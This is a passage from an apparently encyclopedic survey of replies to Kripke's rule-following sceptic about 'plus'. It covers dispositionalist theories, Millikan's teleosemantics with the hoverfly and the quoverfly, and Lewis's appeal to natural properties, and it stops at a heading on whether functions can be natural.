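The theory explains occasional errors well. If the woman forgets to carry in a long sum, she makes a mistake because she is disposed to carry there in normal situations. Berg (2025), in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, objects that this does not explain what she means in abnormal situations. But she can have a disposition even when conditions prevent her from showing it. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, and an exhausted woman is still disposed to answer "38" when rested.

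The man who always forgets is a harder case. He is sober, well rested and undisturbed, and he gets 28 every time he tries. He meets all three conditions, so "28" is correct on Warren's theory, as it is on the simple one. Warren could say that counting marbles is another attempt at the same problem, so if the man got 38 that way, his answers would not be stable. But Warren would then have to explain why it is the same problem. Counting and column addition are both ways of finding a sum, but whether the man is trying to find a sum is still in question.

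Berg gives a similar example about trees. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. Someone like him might call both kinds of tree "elm", in good light and in a normal state of mind, while knowing that they are different trees and that "elm" stands for only one of them. On Warren's theory, however, he means *elm or beech*. A dispositionalist could point out that he is also disposed to defer to botanists. Berg replies that this takes the standard from outside the speaker and leaves the botanists' standard unexplained. Deference still helps, since the disposition to defer is the speaker's own, but the dispositionalist must still explain what makes the experts right.

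Warren admits that speakers may sometimes make errors even in normal situations. In a further objection, Berg asks what makes these answers errors if the speaker's dispositions in such situations determine what she means. Warren can say that an isolated error differs from what she would say in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. But this doesn't explain what makes an answer an error if she gives it in most of them.

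The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that Warren's description of normal situations must rule out that a speaker means some quus-like function and gives sums by mistake. There are infinitely many such functions, so it is hard to see how the description could exclude them all without saying that she means addition. This objection assumes too much. In Warren's view, meaning addition consists in giving sums in the right way, so no further fact could make it true that she means a quus-like function and keeps making mistakes. To show that there is a further fact, one needs an example in which a speaker's dispositions seem not to match what he means, like the man who forgets to carry.

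Boghossian's 1989 argument helps to explain why such examples are easy to find. What a person concludes from what he sees depends on his other beliefs, and almost any belief can lead him to a mistake if his other beliefs support that mistake. Someone who sees a currawong, an Australian bird, may think it is a magpie because he believes that magpies look like that, or because he trusts someone who told him it was one. A careless teacher may have taught the man in the addition example to carry only when adding three or more numbers. He would then be reasoning correctly from a false belief, with nothing interfering with his mind.

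To rule out all such errors, a theorist would have to describe a situation in which the man has none of the beliefs that could mislead him. There are endlessly many such beliefs, and they mislead him because of their content. To describe the situation in naturalistic terms, the theorist would already need a naturalistic account of content, which is what the theory was supposed to provide. Boghossian concludes that no dispositional theory can succeed. Strictly, the argument works only against theories that need conditions in which error is impossible, and Warren does not claim to have found such conditions. But he does need conditions in which errors are rare, and a false belief about how to add can produce frequent errors.

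### Other ways of selecting dispositions

Perhaps Kripke set the dispositionalist too hard a task. Båve, in *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions*, notes that nobody would say that to mean prime by "prime" is to be disposed to tell, for every number, whether it is prime. More plausibly, a speaker has to accept something obvious that defines the word. For "plus", Båve suggests an inference: if there are m things of one kind and n of another, and nothing is of both kinds, then there are m + n things of one kind or the other.

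This gives the result we want for the man who forgets to carry. When he is shown 19 red marbles and 19 blue ones, he readily agrees that there are 19 + 19 marbles that are red or blue. He means addition because he accepts this, and his answer "28" is a mistake because there are 38 marbles. On this account, even the man who refuses to accept the count of the marbles may mean addition.

But the inference contains other words, such as "or" and the numerals, and the sceptic can ask what they mean. Båve works out his theory in detail only for the concept *and*. Roughly, someone has this concept if she would infer "p" from "p and q", and "p and q" from "p" together with "q", whenever she considered doing so and had no reason not to. Considering an inference and having a reason are both states with content, so the theory may be a good account of what is special about *and*, but it isn't the fully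 reductive account Kripke's sceptic demands.

Horwich offers another way to select dispositions in the *use theory* he develops in *Meaning* (1998) and later books. He thinks that a basic regularity in which sentences people accept, combined with other factors, explains all their uses of a word, and that this regularity constitutes the word's meaning. For "and", it might be the tendency to accept "p and q" when one accepts both parts. The theorist chooses this regularity because it explains the rest of the word's use, not because it leads to correct answers.

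This applies to the man's "28". If the same basic regularity explains how he uses "plus" for heaps, prices and ages, and he says "28" only because he also forgets to carry, then his forgetting is not part of what he means. If the column method without carrying explains all his uses of the word, he means something else. This seems a sensible place to draw the line, although it may be hard to decide which regularity is basic when several work together.

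Horwich also denies that anyone must be able to infer a word's extension from its regularity of use. If meaning plus consists in having a certain regularity of use, then a word with that regularity stands for addition, because any word that means plus does. This is a fair reply to the demand for a visible link between use and extension, but it does not show that the regularity constitutes meaning plus rather than meaning some function that differs from plus only for inaccessible numbers. Horwich still has to explain how the regularity for plus would differ from the regularity for that other function.

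Jackman defends a *holistic* dispositionalism, in which all of a speaker's dispositions together determine what she means. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, Kripke's objections work against *atomistic* dispositionalism, which bases the meaning of a word on an individual disposition to use it. For the man who forgets to carry, answering "28" for 19 + 19 is only one disposition among many. He may also be disposed to count 38 marbles, to object if a shopkeeper gives him 28 eggs for two trays of 19, and to trust a calculator. If addition makes the best sense of all these dispositions, it is reasonable to treat "28" as an error. But it is difficult to say what "best" means, because several functions may fit most of his dispositions, and the theory needs a way to weigh them that does not already favour addition.

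Fodor proposed a different kind of test. Both horses and horsey-looking cows cause the woman to say "horse", but cows would not make her say it if horses did not, whereas horses would still make her say it even if cows never did. Fodor calls this *asymmetric dependence*. On his theory, her word means horse because her errors depend on her correct uses and not the reverse. He can state the theory without the words "correct" and "error" by specifying only which causal connections would survive without which others.

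Fodor's theory applies less clearly to sums. Numbers do not cause anyone to say anything, so the dependence would have to hold between ways of responding to "plus". Suppose a man using the column method answers "28" where counting would give "38". If he uses the method only because he thinks it agrees with counting, and would give it up if he found that it did not, then his answer depends on counting, and Fodor could call it an error. A man who always trusts the column method shows no such dependence.

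Even for horses, the result of Fodor's test depends on how the connection between horses and the word "horse" is broken. If horses came to look like zebras, a speaker might stop calling them "horse" but still apply the word to cows that look like horses. Fodor has to exclude this case, and he cannot do so on the ground that the speaker's word would still mean horse. Boghossian thought the theory faced the same difficulties as theories that appeal to ideal conditions.

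### Whether ideal responses set a standard

If one of these theories identified the right function for every speaker, it would meet the extensionality condition but would still have to meet Kripke's normativity condition. A dispositionalist might try to meet that condition with Boghossian's idea that a speaker's ideal answers provide a standard for her actual ones. In 1989, Boghossian suggested that the ideal answers might be those she gives when her mind is working properly.

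A difference between two sets of answers does not by itself determine which set is correct. If a clock runs slower in the cold than in a warm room, we need a reason to treat its warm-room rate as the correct one. For clocks, the reason is what we use them for. For minds, it has to come from what Boghossian calls "proper functioning", and the usual way to explain that without mentioning anyone's purposes is through biological history.

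With such a reason, the theory could explain the conditional obligations that nearly everyone accepts. A woman who means addition and wants to speak truly ought to answer "38", even if she is tired and about to say "28". The theory would not imply that she ought to say "38" regardless of what she wants, but the case of the bookkeeper who lied about the safe gives reason to doubt that meaning implies this either. The theory would answer the justification formulation less well, since speakers rarely know how they would respond in ideal conditions.

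Guardo thinks even the conditional version faces a problem, which he calls the *privilege argument* and which develops remarks by Boghossian and Hattiangadi. The tired woman is disposed to answer "38" when rested and "28" when exhausted, and she has both dispositions now. A dispositionalist says that only the disposition to answer "38" matters to what she means. Guardo asks why. It is not enough that the theory then assigns addition to "plus". If Warren's conditions work, they show that we are not hopelessly wrong about most of our words if correct use is use in accordance with the selected dispositions. They don't show that this is what correct use is.

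Guardo wants dispositionalists to explain what is special about the dispositions they choose, which is more than asking for a different theory every time someone proposes one. Neuroscientists can give a similar explanation. They hold that the brain stores general knowledge, such as the fact that elephants have trunks, in parts of the neocortex. When asked what is special about those parts, they can describe patients with injuries there and the results of brain scans.

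He considers three answers that dispositionalists might give. If they say that these dispositions lead to the right answers, they argue in a circle, because "38" is right only if "plus" means addition, and on their view it means addition only if these dispositions determine its meaning. If they appeal to ideal conditions, they have to say which conditions are ideal. A longer life, a bigger brain and better paper give different results, and choosing the conditions that lead to addition is circular again. If they appeal to standard conditions, those in which people usually speak, they have to explain why the usual conditions should determine which answers are correct.

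A dispositionalist can add that when the woman is rested, she looks over the sums she did while exhausted and changes "28" to "38", but she does not make the reverse change when she is exhausted. This difference is a natural fact about her, and it gives her rested answers a special role in her own practice. Those answers also help to explain how she teaches children to add and settles disputes about bills. This is at least the kind of explanation that Guardo's comparison with memory calls for.

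But revisions can also introduce mistakes. A persuasive crank might talk her out of carrying, and she might then change every "38" in her old sums to "28" and never change them back. We would say that he had misled her, but a theory cannot use that description to explain what correct use is. One could count only revisions made in suitable conditions, but Guardo would then ask what makes those conditions suitable. His argument does not rule out an answer, and he allows that there may be some he has not considered. It does show that a theory can assign every word its usual extension without explaining why those dispositions determine meaning.

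### Past cases and later answers

*A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge* (Guardo 2023) targets an assumption that dispositionalists and their critics often share, that the sceptic's puzzle is only about new sums. Kripke says in a footnote that he could do without this assumption. Even if a speaker had thought of every sum and told herself what to answer, the sceptic could reinterpret those instructions.

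Guardo makes the point with a function he calls "grus", modelled on "grue". In the past, x grus y was the same as x plus y, but from now on it is always 5. He imagines a community that has already answered every possible addition problem, always with the sum. When someone asks again for 56 + 56, the correct answer is "112" if "plus" means addition, but "5" if it means grus. The past answers fit both functions, so they do not settle which one "plus" means. Guardo argues that the community's dispositions cannot settle it either, because its members have already manifested all the relevant ones in those answers.

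One could reply that the speakers are disposed to answer "112" today. Guardo argues that if their dispositions do not distinguish between times, they do not have enough structure to rule out a function that does. But if a speaker already has a disposition to answer "112" on her fiftieth birthday, Guardo thinks this state must refer to that day. The state then has content, and the sceptic can ask what makes it refer to her birthday and not to her wedding.

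Neither part of the dilemma seems decisive. A carton of milk may already be disposed to taste sour if someone opens it in a month, although nothing in the milk refers to a date. A speaker's disposition could depend on time in the same way. And if the mechanism in her brain produces "112" whenever someone asks for 56 + 56, regardless of the date, that seems to be a reason to say she does *not* mean grus. We can work out from the mechanism, but not from her past answers, how she would have answered on another day.

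Berg's objection to Warren's stability condition also depends on time. Suppose a speaker repeatedly works out 68 + 57 and always says "125". Berg defines a rule that requires "5" on prime-numbered attempts and "125" on all others. The speaker breaks this rule on 25 of her first 100 attempts, but primes become rarer, so she breaks it on less than 8 per cent of her first million attempts, and the proportion approaches zero as she continues. Her answers therefore become as stable for Berg's rule as Warren requires, although she never says "5".

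Warren could answer that stability concerns a single answer to a question, and that only "125" meets the condition. This excludes Berg's rule, but only by assuming that "plus" stands for something that gives the same result on every attempt. The sceptic will ask what justifies this assumption. A natural reply is that giving the same result is the more regular way to go on, but that reply appeals to something besides dispositions.

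A dispositionalist must also decide what to say when dispositions change. Suppose the man carried correctly until he hit his head last year, and has answered "28" ever since. He may be making a mistake, as his earlier dispositions suggest, or he may now mean something else by "plus", as his present ones suggest. If he still wants to use the word as he did before, "28" seems to be a mistake, but wanting this is itself a state with content, which the dispositionalist must also explain.

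In *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism*, Guardo (2025) later defends a dispositional view of his own that gives up the search for a standard of correctness. He accepts the sceptic's conclusion that there is no mental state of meaning something by a word, but denies that this makes communication impossible. On his view, we should think of meaning as agreement in dispositions or, for a speaker on her own, as the stability of her dispositions.

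This avoids the privilege argument, because Guardo no longer claims that some dispositions determine which answers are correct, but it means giving up the extensionality condition. When the man says "28", he gives a different answer from people who say "38", and this may explain why he has trouble sharing a bill with them. If he lived alone and always said "28", his dispositions would be stable, and on this view there would be no further question of whether he had got the sum wrong.

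## Theories of biological purpose

*Teleosemantics* is a family of theories that explain content through biological functions. A heart's function is to pump blood, even when it is too diseased to do so. Such a heart falls short of a standard that it has no disposition to meet, and dispositional theories of meaning have trouble explaining how anything could fall short in this way. Defenders of teleosemantics hope that functions can supply the standard by which some uses of a word are incorrect. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan, who did much to develop this approach, presented it in 1990 as a reply to Kripke's sceptic.

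The approach also suggests an answer to Guardo's privilege argument. A heart makes a noise as well as pumping blood, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Similarly, if some of a speaker's dispositions explain why she has the mechanisms behind her speech, we can justify privileging those dispositions without first deciding which of her answers are right.

### Proper functions

Millikan calls what a thing is for its *proper function*. As Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, roughly defines it, a thing has doing F as a proper function if it meets one of two conditions:

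- It is a copy of earlier things that did F, partly because of the features it copies, and it exists because they did F.
- It is the product of a device whose own function, in its circumstances, was to do F, and which normally does F by producing things like this.

A heart meets the first condition. The second covers *derived* functions, such as those of a chameleon's particular colour. The mechanism in the chameleon's skin has the function of matching the skin to whatever the animal is sitting on. If it is sitting on a yellow leaf, its yellow colour has the derived function of hiding it there, even if no chameleon has sat on a leaf of that shade before.

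Neither condition mentions anyone's intentions, so a theory can use functions to explain content without already assuming it. Karen Neander's definition for bodily organs is narrower. On her account, an organ's function is whatever organs of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes for that organ.

William Harvey discovered what the heart does long before anyone knew about natural selection, so he cannot have had in mind Millikan's definition of function in terms of natural selection. Millikan replies that she is explaining what functions turn out to be, as chemists do when they say that water is H₂O, rather than analysing the ordinary concept of a function.

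### The hoverfly's two rules

In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990), Millikan starts from the idea that meaning to follow a rule is having the purpose of following it. If the speaker had to state this purpose to herself, the sceptic could reinterpret the statement. Millikan concludes that some purposes must be *unexpressed*, and she takes these to be biological. A creature can then conform to a rule on purpose without representing it, which is different from merely happening to behave as the rule requires.

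Her example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after passing females. He turns so as to intercept a female instead of flying straight at her. Since females are all about the same size, he first sees them from about the same distance, 0.7 metres, and they fly at a standard speed of about 8 metres per second. Given his own acceleration, geometry settles how far he has to turn. Suppose that *a* is the angle of her image from the centre of his retina, and *v* is the speed of the image in degrees per second. The biologists Collett and Land found that he follows this rule:

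turn = *a* − *v*/10 ± 180°

If the image is at 60° and moving at 100° per second, then 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, so the male hoverfly should turn 130° in the opposite direction. Turning 130° is his biological purpose even if no hoverfly has ever received this exact image, because the general rule requires it. Millikan hopes to explain in the same way why a sum that nobody has done has a right answer.

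Millikan calls the rule about the moving spot *proximal* because it concerns what happens at the surface of the fly's body. Conforming to it gives a male hoverfly a chance of also conforming to a *distal* rule about the world beyond, "if you see a female, catch it". Males also dart after pebbles and distant birds, and when they do, they conform to the proximal rule but break the distal one. A male's dispositions fit the rule "chase anything that looks this size", but chasing birds never helped to produce more hoverflies, so it is not one of his purposes. Both rules still apply to a blind male, even though he has no disposition to chase anything.

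This gives Millikan a promising treatment of error. The woman who says "horse" when she sees a horsey-looking cow may be using her eyes as well as anyone could. Her method of recognizing horses by their looks is like the proximal rule, but she has broken the distal rule about horses that the method serves. Individuals can also follow the same distal rule by different means. Male houseflies catch females by tracking them, and Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear, spoke English although she had very different evidence from most speakers for what she said.

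Millikan therefore doesn't need to describe conditions in which no false belief could mislead the speaker, which Boghossian thought couldn't be done without mentioning content. The distal rule depends on what happened when the mechanism succeeded, even if it rarely did. A sperm's tail, for example, is for reaching an ovum, though most sperm never reach one. The distinction is also her best reply to John Haugeland, who argued that biological rules cannot provide a foundation for telling the truth, as Toribio (2008) reports in *Normativity*. A creature that is working perfectly can still fail to do what its behaviour is for, just as a careful speaker can say something false.

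### The quoverfly

Suppose no female's image has ever crossed a male's retina clockwise at between 500° and 510° per second. Then every past success also fits what Millikan calls the *quoverfly rule*. Under this rule, the male turns as before unless the image is moving clockwise at one of those speeds, in which case he does nothing. The quoverfly rule is to the hoverfly's rule as quaddition is to addition.

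Millikan replies that males did not catch females *because* they conformed to the quoverfly rule. We can drop the clause about the gap without weakening the explanation of their success, so the clause adds nothing to it. Similarly, her coat keeps her warm because it is fur-lined, not because it is fur-lined and red.

She then makes the case harder by supposing all normal males have a blind spot for these speeds. Now the quoverfly rule fits their dispositions as well as their history. But she says their purpose is still to follow the original rule, because doing nothing at these speeds never helped their ancestors reproduce. If this reply works, it also deals with finitude. A person's inability to take in very long numbers would limit how well they can add, without being part of what they mean by "plus".

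In a lecture handout, *Naturalistic Reduction*, Stephen Yablo (2011) asks why the quoverfly rule isn't explanatory, since every male that caught a female conformed to it. The sceptic can also describe the flies in a vocabulary in which the quoverfly rule is simple and the ordinary rule needs an extra clause. Millikan admits that she assumes the quoverfly rule's extra clause is objectively a complication. Her assumption depends on a difference between natural properties and artificial ones like grue, or between laws of nature and mere regularities. She answers that her task is to solve Kripke's problem, not to defend common-sense views about what exists.

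Millikan could add that a turn of the right size leads to a capture because of the laws of motion, which the sceptic has not questioned and which also hold when the image is in the gap. If a female had flown past at 505° per second, a male who followed the ordinary rule could have caught her, and a male who did nothing could not have. But this real difference between the rules concerns what *would* have happened, whereas selection works on what did happen. To get from the past captures to a purpose that covers the gap, Millikan still needs the idea that the general law explains them better than a law with an exception. Whether a theory of meaning is entitled to this idea is a separate question.

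Millikan's theory faces a separate difficulty with conditions that help explain why a signal was useful. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, and they benefit when these things are food. On Millikan's theory, the signal in the frog's brain therefore means that frog food is present. But an infected fly would not have helped the frog's ancestors, nor would a healthy fly with a hungry crow beside it. Neander objected that the signal should then mean something like *food that is not infected, with no crow nearby*. We can't dismiss these added conditions as irrelevant, because they helped determine whether the frog's ancestors benefited from snapping.

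According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004, revised 2022), Millikan answers that the frog's eyes receive no information about infections or crows, so its visual system cannot have the function of signalling their absence. This is plausible for frogs, but it makes content depend on what a mechanism is sensitive to as well as on how it helped. That is awkward for the hoverfly with a blind spot, which is not sensitive to images that fall there.

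On Neander's own theory, a sensory state represents whatever the system was selected for responding to by producing that state. A frog's visual system has never responded to nutritional value as such, so its signal means that something small, dark and moving is there. This helps with the first version of the quoverfly. If the mechanism works in the same way at every speed, including those in the gap, selection cannot have favoured it for switching off there. If there is a blind spot, however, her theory gives no reason to say that the mechanism has the function of responding to images in it. Neander also restricts the theory to perception, so it would have to be extended to cover "plus".

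Teleosemanticists disagree about how much of this indeterminacy matters. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan accepts that what selection has favoured is often vague, but she thinks the vagueness is local and narrowly limited. That may be acceptable for frogs, since a theory doesn't need to settle whether a frog thinks of flies or of food, but it isn't acceptable for addition. If a speaker's history leaves open even one function like quaddition, the sceptic can ask why she doesn't mean that function instead of addition.

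### From learned habits to new sums

Unlike hoverflies, which inherit their rule, people have to learn to add. Millikan uses the example of a rat that becomes ill after eating soap to show how a creature can acquire purposes. Rats have an inborn mechanism for avoiding any taste that came shortly before an illness. Once this rat is ill, it has the purpose of avoiding whatever tastes like soap, even if no earlier rat ever ate soap, and even if soap is harmless and an infection caused the illness. Learned purposes can also be unnatural in the ordinary sense. A circus poodle that rides a bicycle for food does so on purpose, because it learned the trick through mechanisms that helped earlier dogs get food.

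Millikan thinks people come to mean plus by "plus" in a similar way. They have inborn principles for forming concepts, which operate on their training in arithmetic. The resulting purpose can cover sums that no ancestor did and that the learner has never seen. She leaves it to psychologists to find out what the principles are.

This last step is the weakest in her argument. The rat's new rule follows logically from its inborn rule and the fact that it became ill after eating soap. Nobody has stated an inborn rule that, combined with a few hundred classroom sums, implies that one should answer "125" to 68 + 57. Whatever the rule is, a sceptic can suggest a bent version that gives the usual results for everything our ancestors learned but a different result for large sums. Derived functions are therefore only as determinate as the inborn rule they come from, and they provide no new defence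 against bent rules.

Millikan also argues on general grounds that ordinary intentions must be biological purposes, because otherwise belief, desire and intention would be accidental by-products of systems that evolved to do something else. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* accepts that intentions and the brain mechanisms behind them have functions, but denies that these functions are all that makes intentions purposeful. A person's intention can have one kind of purpose, which explains what she is doing now, while the mechanism that produces it has another, which explains why creatures like her have such a mechanism. If so, Millikan might explain why people can learn arithmetic, but not what a particular person means by "plus".

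Other critics, such as Christopher Peacocke, doubt that selection could account for thoughts about things that made no difference to our ancestors. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, replies that these critics underestimate derived functions. The chameleon's mechanism has a *relational* function, to match the skin to the background, so it can give rise to endless new functions as the background changes. People may have mechanisms whose relational function is to form a concept of whatever they have just come across. If someone hears about democracy for the first time, the resulting concept has the function of collecting information about democracies, although democracy played no part in human evolution.

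Roloff shows that novelty alone is no objection to teleosemantics, but the sceptic's problem does not depend on addition being new. A child who has just seen twenty sums has come across examples of both addition and quaddition, so a mechanism for forming concepts of "whatever she has come across" could produce either.

Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, describe selection within a single lifetime. They imagine a rat living where red things are edible and blue things are not. Red things activate one connection in its brain and blue things activate another, and at first both connections lead it to eat. Eating red things brings a reward, so its brain keeps the first connection and loses the second. The surviving connection now has the function of making the rat eat, and on the usual version of teleosemantics, its activity means that something edible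 is there. Garson and Papineau thus reject the requirement that a thing be a copy to acquire a function through selection, and hold that it is enough for the thing to have persisted, in competition with others, because of what it did.

This seems a better model of a schoolchild than the hoverfly is. A teacher's approval might strengthen the connections that lead to correct sums and weaken the others. But the answers the teacher approves may all fit quaddition too. Although the history is shorter, the theorist must again say that the child's brain kept a connection because it helped her to add, not because it helped her to quadd.

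Millikan's later work, which Garson and Papineau discuss, suggests a different test. She proposes that people keep or change a new concept depending on whether it leads them to contradict themselves. Suppose a man has one concept for both cotton candy and fibreglass insulation. He tastes some of each and concludes that the stuff is sweet and that it isn't, so he has to split the concept in two. Applied to arithmetic, the test would detect a child who quadds but counts normally, because she would work out that 68 marbles and 57 marbles make 5, then push them together and count 125. It would not detect a child who also quounts, since her results would agree. She would run into a different problem when she tried to give one marble each to 125 children after saying there were only 5 marbles. But this check, too, only covers numbers up to the size of the largest heap anyone has shared out.

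Nicholas Shea's *varitel semantics* (2018) allows content to depend on more than one kind of relation between a mind and the world. A system's internal states may carry information about things, or their relations to one another may mirror the relations between those things. The states have content if the system uses these relations to produce results that natural selection, learning or its own survival has stabilised. Structure seems a natural basis for the meaning of "plus", since the steps of column addition mirror what happens when we join and regroup heaps of objects, including heaps we have never joined. But any finite structure mirrors many others. Shea selects the one that explains the system's past success, so he has to explain why a deviant structure that fits the same past cases would explain that success less well.

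### Whether a failure of function breaches an "ought"

If selection does settle that "plus" is for adding, the speaker who answers "5" fails to do what her mechanisms are for. Millikan thinks meaning needs no further normativity. Purposes set standards, and a sincere speaker has the purpose of saying what is true. Liars, such as the bookkeeper who answers "135", are no problem for this view because they are not speaking sincerely.

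David Papineau, another leading teleosemanticist, denies that biological functions are normative at all. In *Normativity and Judgement* (1999), a symposium by Papineau and Tanney, he calls it a "vulgar, and indeed dangerous, error" to infer that something ought to do what evolution designed it to do. Human knuckles may have evolved for hitting people, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to hit people. Likewise, he holds that beliefs have the function of matching the facts, but that this does not show they ought to match them. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that defenders of teleosemantics may all agree that no "ought" follows from a function without further premises. When they speak of norms, they usually mean only that things can malfunction.

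Papineau is right about knuckles, and his point counts against any attempt to meet the obligation formulation with functions alone, but not against teleosemantics if the anti-normativists are right that meaning implies no such obligation. Papineau thinks that truth matters only for moral or personal reasons. He imagines an elderly man who avoids evidence about his cancer risk because the truth would upset him. The man's belief that the risk is low may fail to do what beliefs are for, but Papineau sees no obvious sense in which the man is acting wrongly.

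So a function has the same role as the score in Rosen's example of the pianist. A critic may object that a score is a standard because people accept it as one, whereas nobody accepts the standards set by natural selection. Millikan can answer that hearts failed before anyone studied them. But she has then explained a kind of failure that hearts and speakers share, and someone who thinks a wrong answer involves a further kind of fault will say she has left that fault out.

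### A history the speaker does not know

The justification formulation is harder for teleosemantics to answer, since few speakers know anything about how their brain mechanisms were selected. Millikan observes in a footnote that Kripke seems to think of a justification as something open to consciousness. She says that if his real worry is that nothing open to consciousness fixes what a speaker means, she will not try to remove it, and that nobody would have thought of dispositions as an answer to it. But Kripke's jack-in-the-box complaint is that dispositions fail to answer this worry, so he may well have been asking for what she declines to provide.

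Millikan can distinguish skill from luck. If a gust of wind turns a hoverfly to the correct angle, the fly does what the rule requires but shows no competence. Competence requires that the fly succeed in the way its ancestors normally did. The man who gives correct sums after a blow to the head is in some ways like the fly in the wind. However reliable he is, his ability did not come from a mechanism working as selection shaped it to. So Millikan can agree that his first answer is a leap in the dark and deny that an ordinary speaker's is, even if the ordinary speaker is unaware of what makes the difference. Only someone who accepts the internalist premise must deny that this difference can justify the speaker's answer.

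Guardo's simpler point, that speakers know what they mean without inference, seems to count even more strongly against theories based on evolutionary history than against dispositional ones. It helps Millikan that, unlike the dispositionalists Guardo has in mind, she is not analysing the concept of meaning. She can also reply to those who ask how we know that we don't mean quus. If we did, "plus" would mean quus, and we would say so in the words "we all mean plus". Whatever fixes the meaning of a speaker's word also fixes the meaning of her statement about it, so the statement is true. This explains why the speaker is not wrong about what she means, but it doesn't give her a reason for her answer, because she would be equally right if she meant quaddition and said "5".

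Teleosemantics also implies that an exact double of the speaker, formed by chance from scattered molecules, would mean nothing by "plus", though it would answer every question as the speaker does. Many philosophers find this incredible. Millikan accepts that the double's heart would have no function, since it is not a copy of anything, and the same reasoning applies to the double's words. Millikan compares the double to fool's gold, which can deceive people who understand the word "gold". Papineau has suggested instead that teleosemantics describes what content is in the actual world, so our judgments about merely possible doubles do not matter. Peter Schulte objects that a theory cannot reduce content to selection and also allow that there could be content without selection.

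The double's words might soon acquire meaning. On Garson and Papineau's account, its brain could acquire functions as soon as it began to keep some connections and lose others because of what they did. It could not acquire derived functions, because, as Roloff acknowledges, these need a mechanism that has already evolved. In its first minute, the double has neither sort of function, but it can still work out 68 + 57 on paper and point to the steps if someone asks why it said "125". So even if the speaker's history gives her words a meaning that the double's words lack, it gives her no reason that the double could not also cite.

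## The appeal to natural properties and regular continuations

Millikan's answer to the quoverfly rule works only if the extra clause makes the rule more complicated in every vocabulary, including the sceptic's. The American philosopher David Lewis thought that the world contains differences of this kind, which do not depend on vocabulary, and that a theory of meaning may use them. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis 1983), he distinguishes *natural* properties, which make the things that share them genuinely alike, from the countless properties that do not. Having unit charge is perfectly natural, being either a spoon or a river is extremely unnatural, and most of the properties we have words for fall somewhere in between.

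Lewis accepts that everything a speaker has said, done and thought may fit quaddition as well as addition. But he holds that adding is more natural than quadding, which is "worse by a disjunction", because someone who quadds either gives the sum or gives 5, depending on the case. Addition is therefore the better candidate for what the speaker means, and she means it unless something about her favours quaddition.

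Lewis also uses naturalness to explain what a law of nature is. He thinks laws are the regularities in whichever true description of the world best combines simplicity with information. But simplicity depends on vocabulary. For any theory, however complicated, one can invent a predicate "F" that applies to things exactly when the theory is true, and then state the theory as "Everything is F". Lewis prevents this by requiring the basic words of the description to stand for perfectly natural properties.

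### Green, grue and bleen

The same idea applies to "green" and to Goodman's "grue", which is true of green things before midnight and of blue things afterwards. (Goodman's own definition mentions when people observe a thing, but this makes no difference here.) Everything that people called "green" before midnight was also grue, so their use of the word fits both properties. According to Lewis, they meant green because green is more natural.

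One might object that grue only looks more complicated because we already have the words "green" and "blue". Goodman also introduced the word "bleen", which applies to blue things before midnight and to green things afterwards. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "grue before midnight and bleen afterwards", and to them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a time. As Jared Warren points out in *Gruesome Counterfactuals* (*dialectica*, 2021), nobody disputes these definitions, so whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on the language.

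Lewis can accept this because he compares definitions only in a language whose basic words stand for perfectly natural properties, and he leaves it to physicists to discover what those are. Green and grue do seem to differ physically. A leaf can stay green past midnight without changing, but to stay grue it has to turn blue, which requires some change in its surface.

### How interpretation selects addition

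On Lewis's view, a person's mental states have the content that the best interpretation of her assigns them. An interpretation must first satisfy *principles of fit*, which concern what causes her states and what they dispose her to do. For example, a state is a good candidate for the intention to raise one's hand only if it typically makes the hand go up. But these principles allow absurd interpretations, because one wrong assignment of content can compensate for another.

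Lewis shows this with a simplified model. An interpretation gives the person a probability and a value for every possible world, that is, every complete way things might be. It fits if, whatever evidence she receives, she does something with at least as high an expected value as any alternative. We can group together worlds in which all her evidence and behaviour are the same. Fit depends only on each group's total probability and the expected value within it, so swapping worlds within a group doesn't affect fit.

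Suppose a group contains just two worlds. A woman sees and does the same things in both, but people she never meets flourish in one and suffer in the other. Given that one of these worlds is actual, two interpretations might be:

| World | Sensible interpretation | Perverse interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers flourish | probability 0.9, value 10 | probability 0.1, value 0 |
| Strangers suffer | probability 0.1, value 0 | probability 0.9, value 10 |

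The expected value is 9 on both interpretations, so they fit her behaviour equally well. On the second, however, she is nearly sure that strangers are suffering and wants them to suffer.

To exclude such interpretations, Lewis adds *principles of charity*, which presume that a person has the attitudes it would be reasonable to have after a life like hers. These principles favour attitudes with more natural contents. For example, they favour a desire to live a long life over a desire to live a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. They also favour an intention to add over an intention to quadd.

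The presumption can be overturned. Someone might decide to quadd from tomorrow, to tease the philosophers, and she would then intend to quadd. But she has to say or think something that fits quaddition better than addition, whereas "addition can win by default". Kripke's sceptic searches the speaker's mind for something that favours addition and finds nothing. Lewis replies that if nothing there favours either function, she means addition.

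For Lewis, to have a content is to be assigned it by the interpretation that does best on fit and charity together, so naturalness helps make it true that she means addition. This differs from the appeal to simplicity that the sceptic dismissed, which treated simplicity as evidence for a fact about what she means.

The sceptic might try to reinterpret the word "natural", as he did with "count". Putnam had argued in this way that any constraint we state on the meaning of our words only adds more words to interpret. Lewis answers that the constraint does not depend on our stating it, because some properties are more natural than others whether or not anyone has said so.

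The proposal also deals well with finitude. A speaker can mean addition without being disposed to give the sum of two enormous numbers. Lewis remarks that she might put her homework aside and complain that the problems are too hard. The man who always forgets to carry is a harder case for the proposal. His answers fit a function without carrying better than they fit addition, so he means addition only if its naturalness outweighs its poorer fit. Lewis says that naturalness and fit must be balanced against each other, but he does not say how much weight each should have. The man's "28" is correct if naturalness counts for too little, but if it counts for too much, people could hardly ever mean anything irregular, however clearly their behaviour pointed to it.

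### Whether functions can be natural

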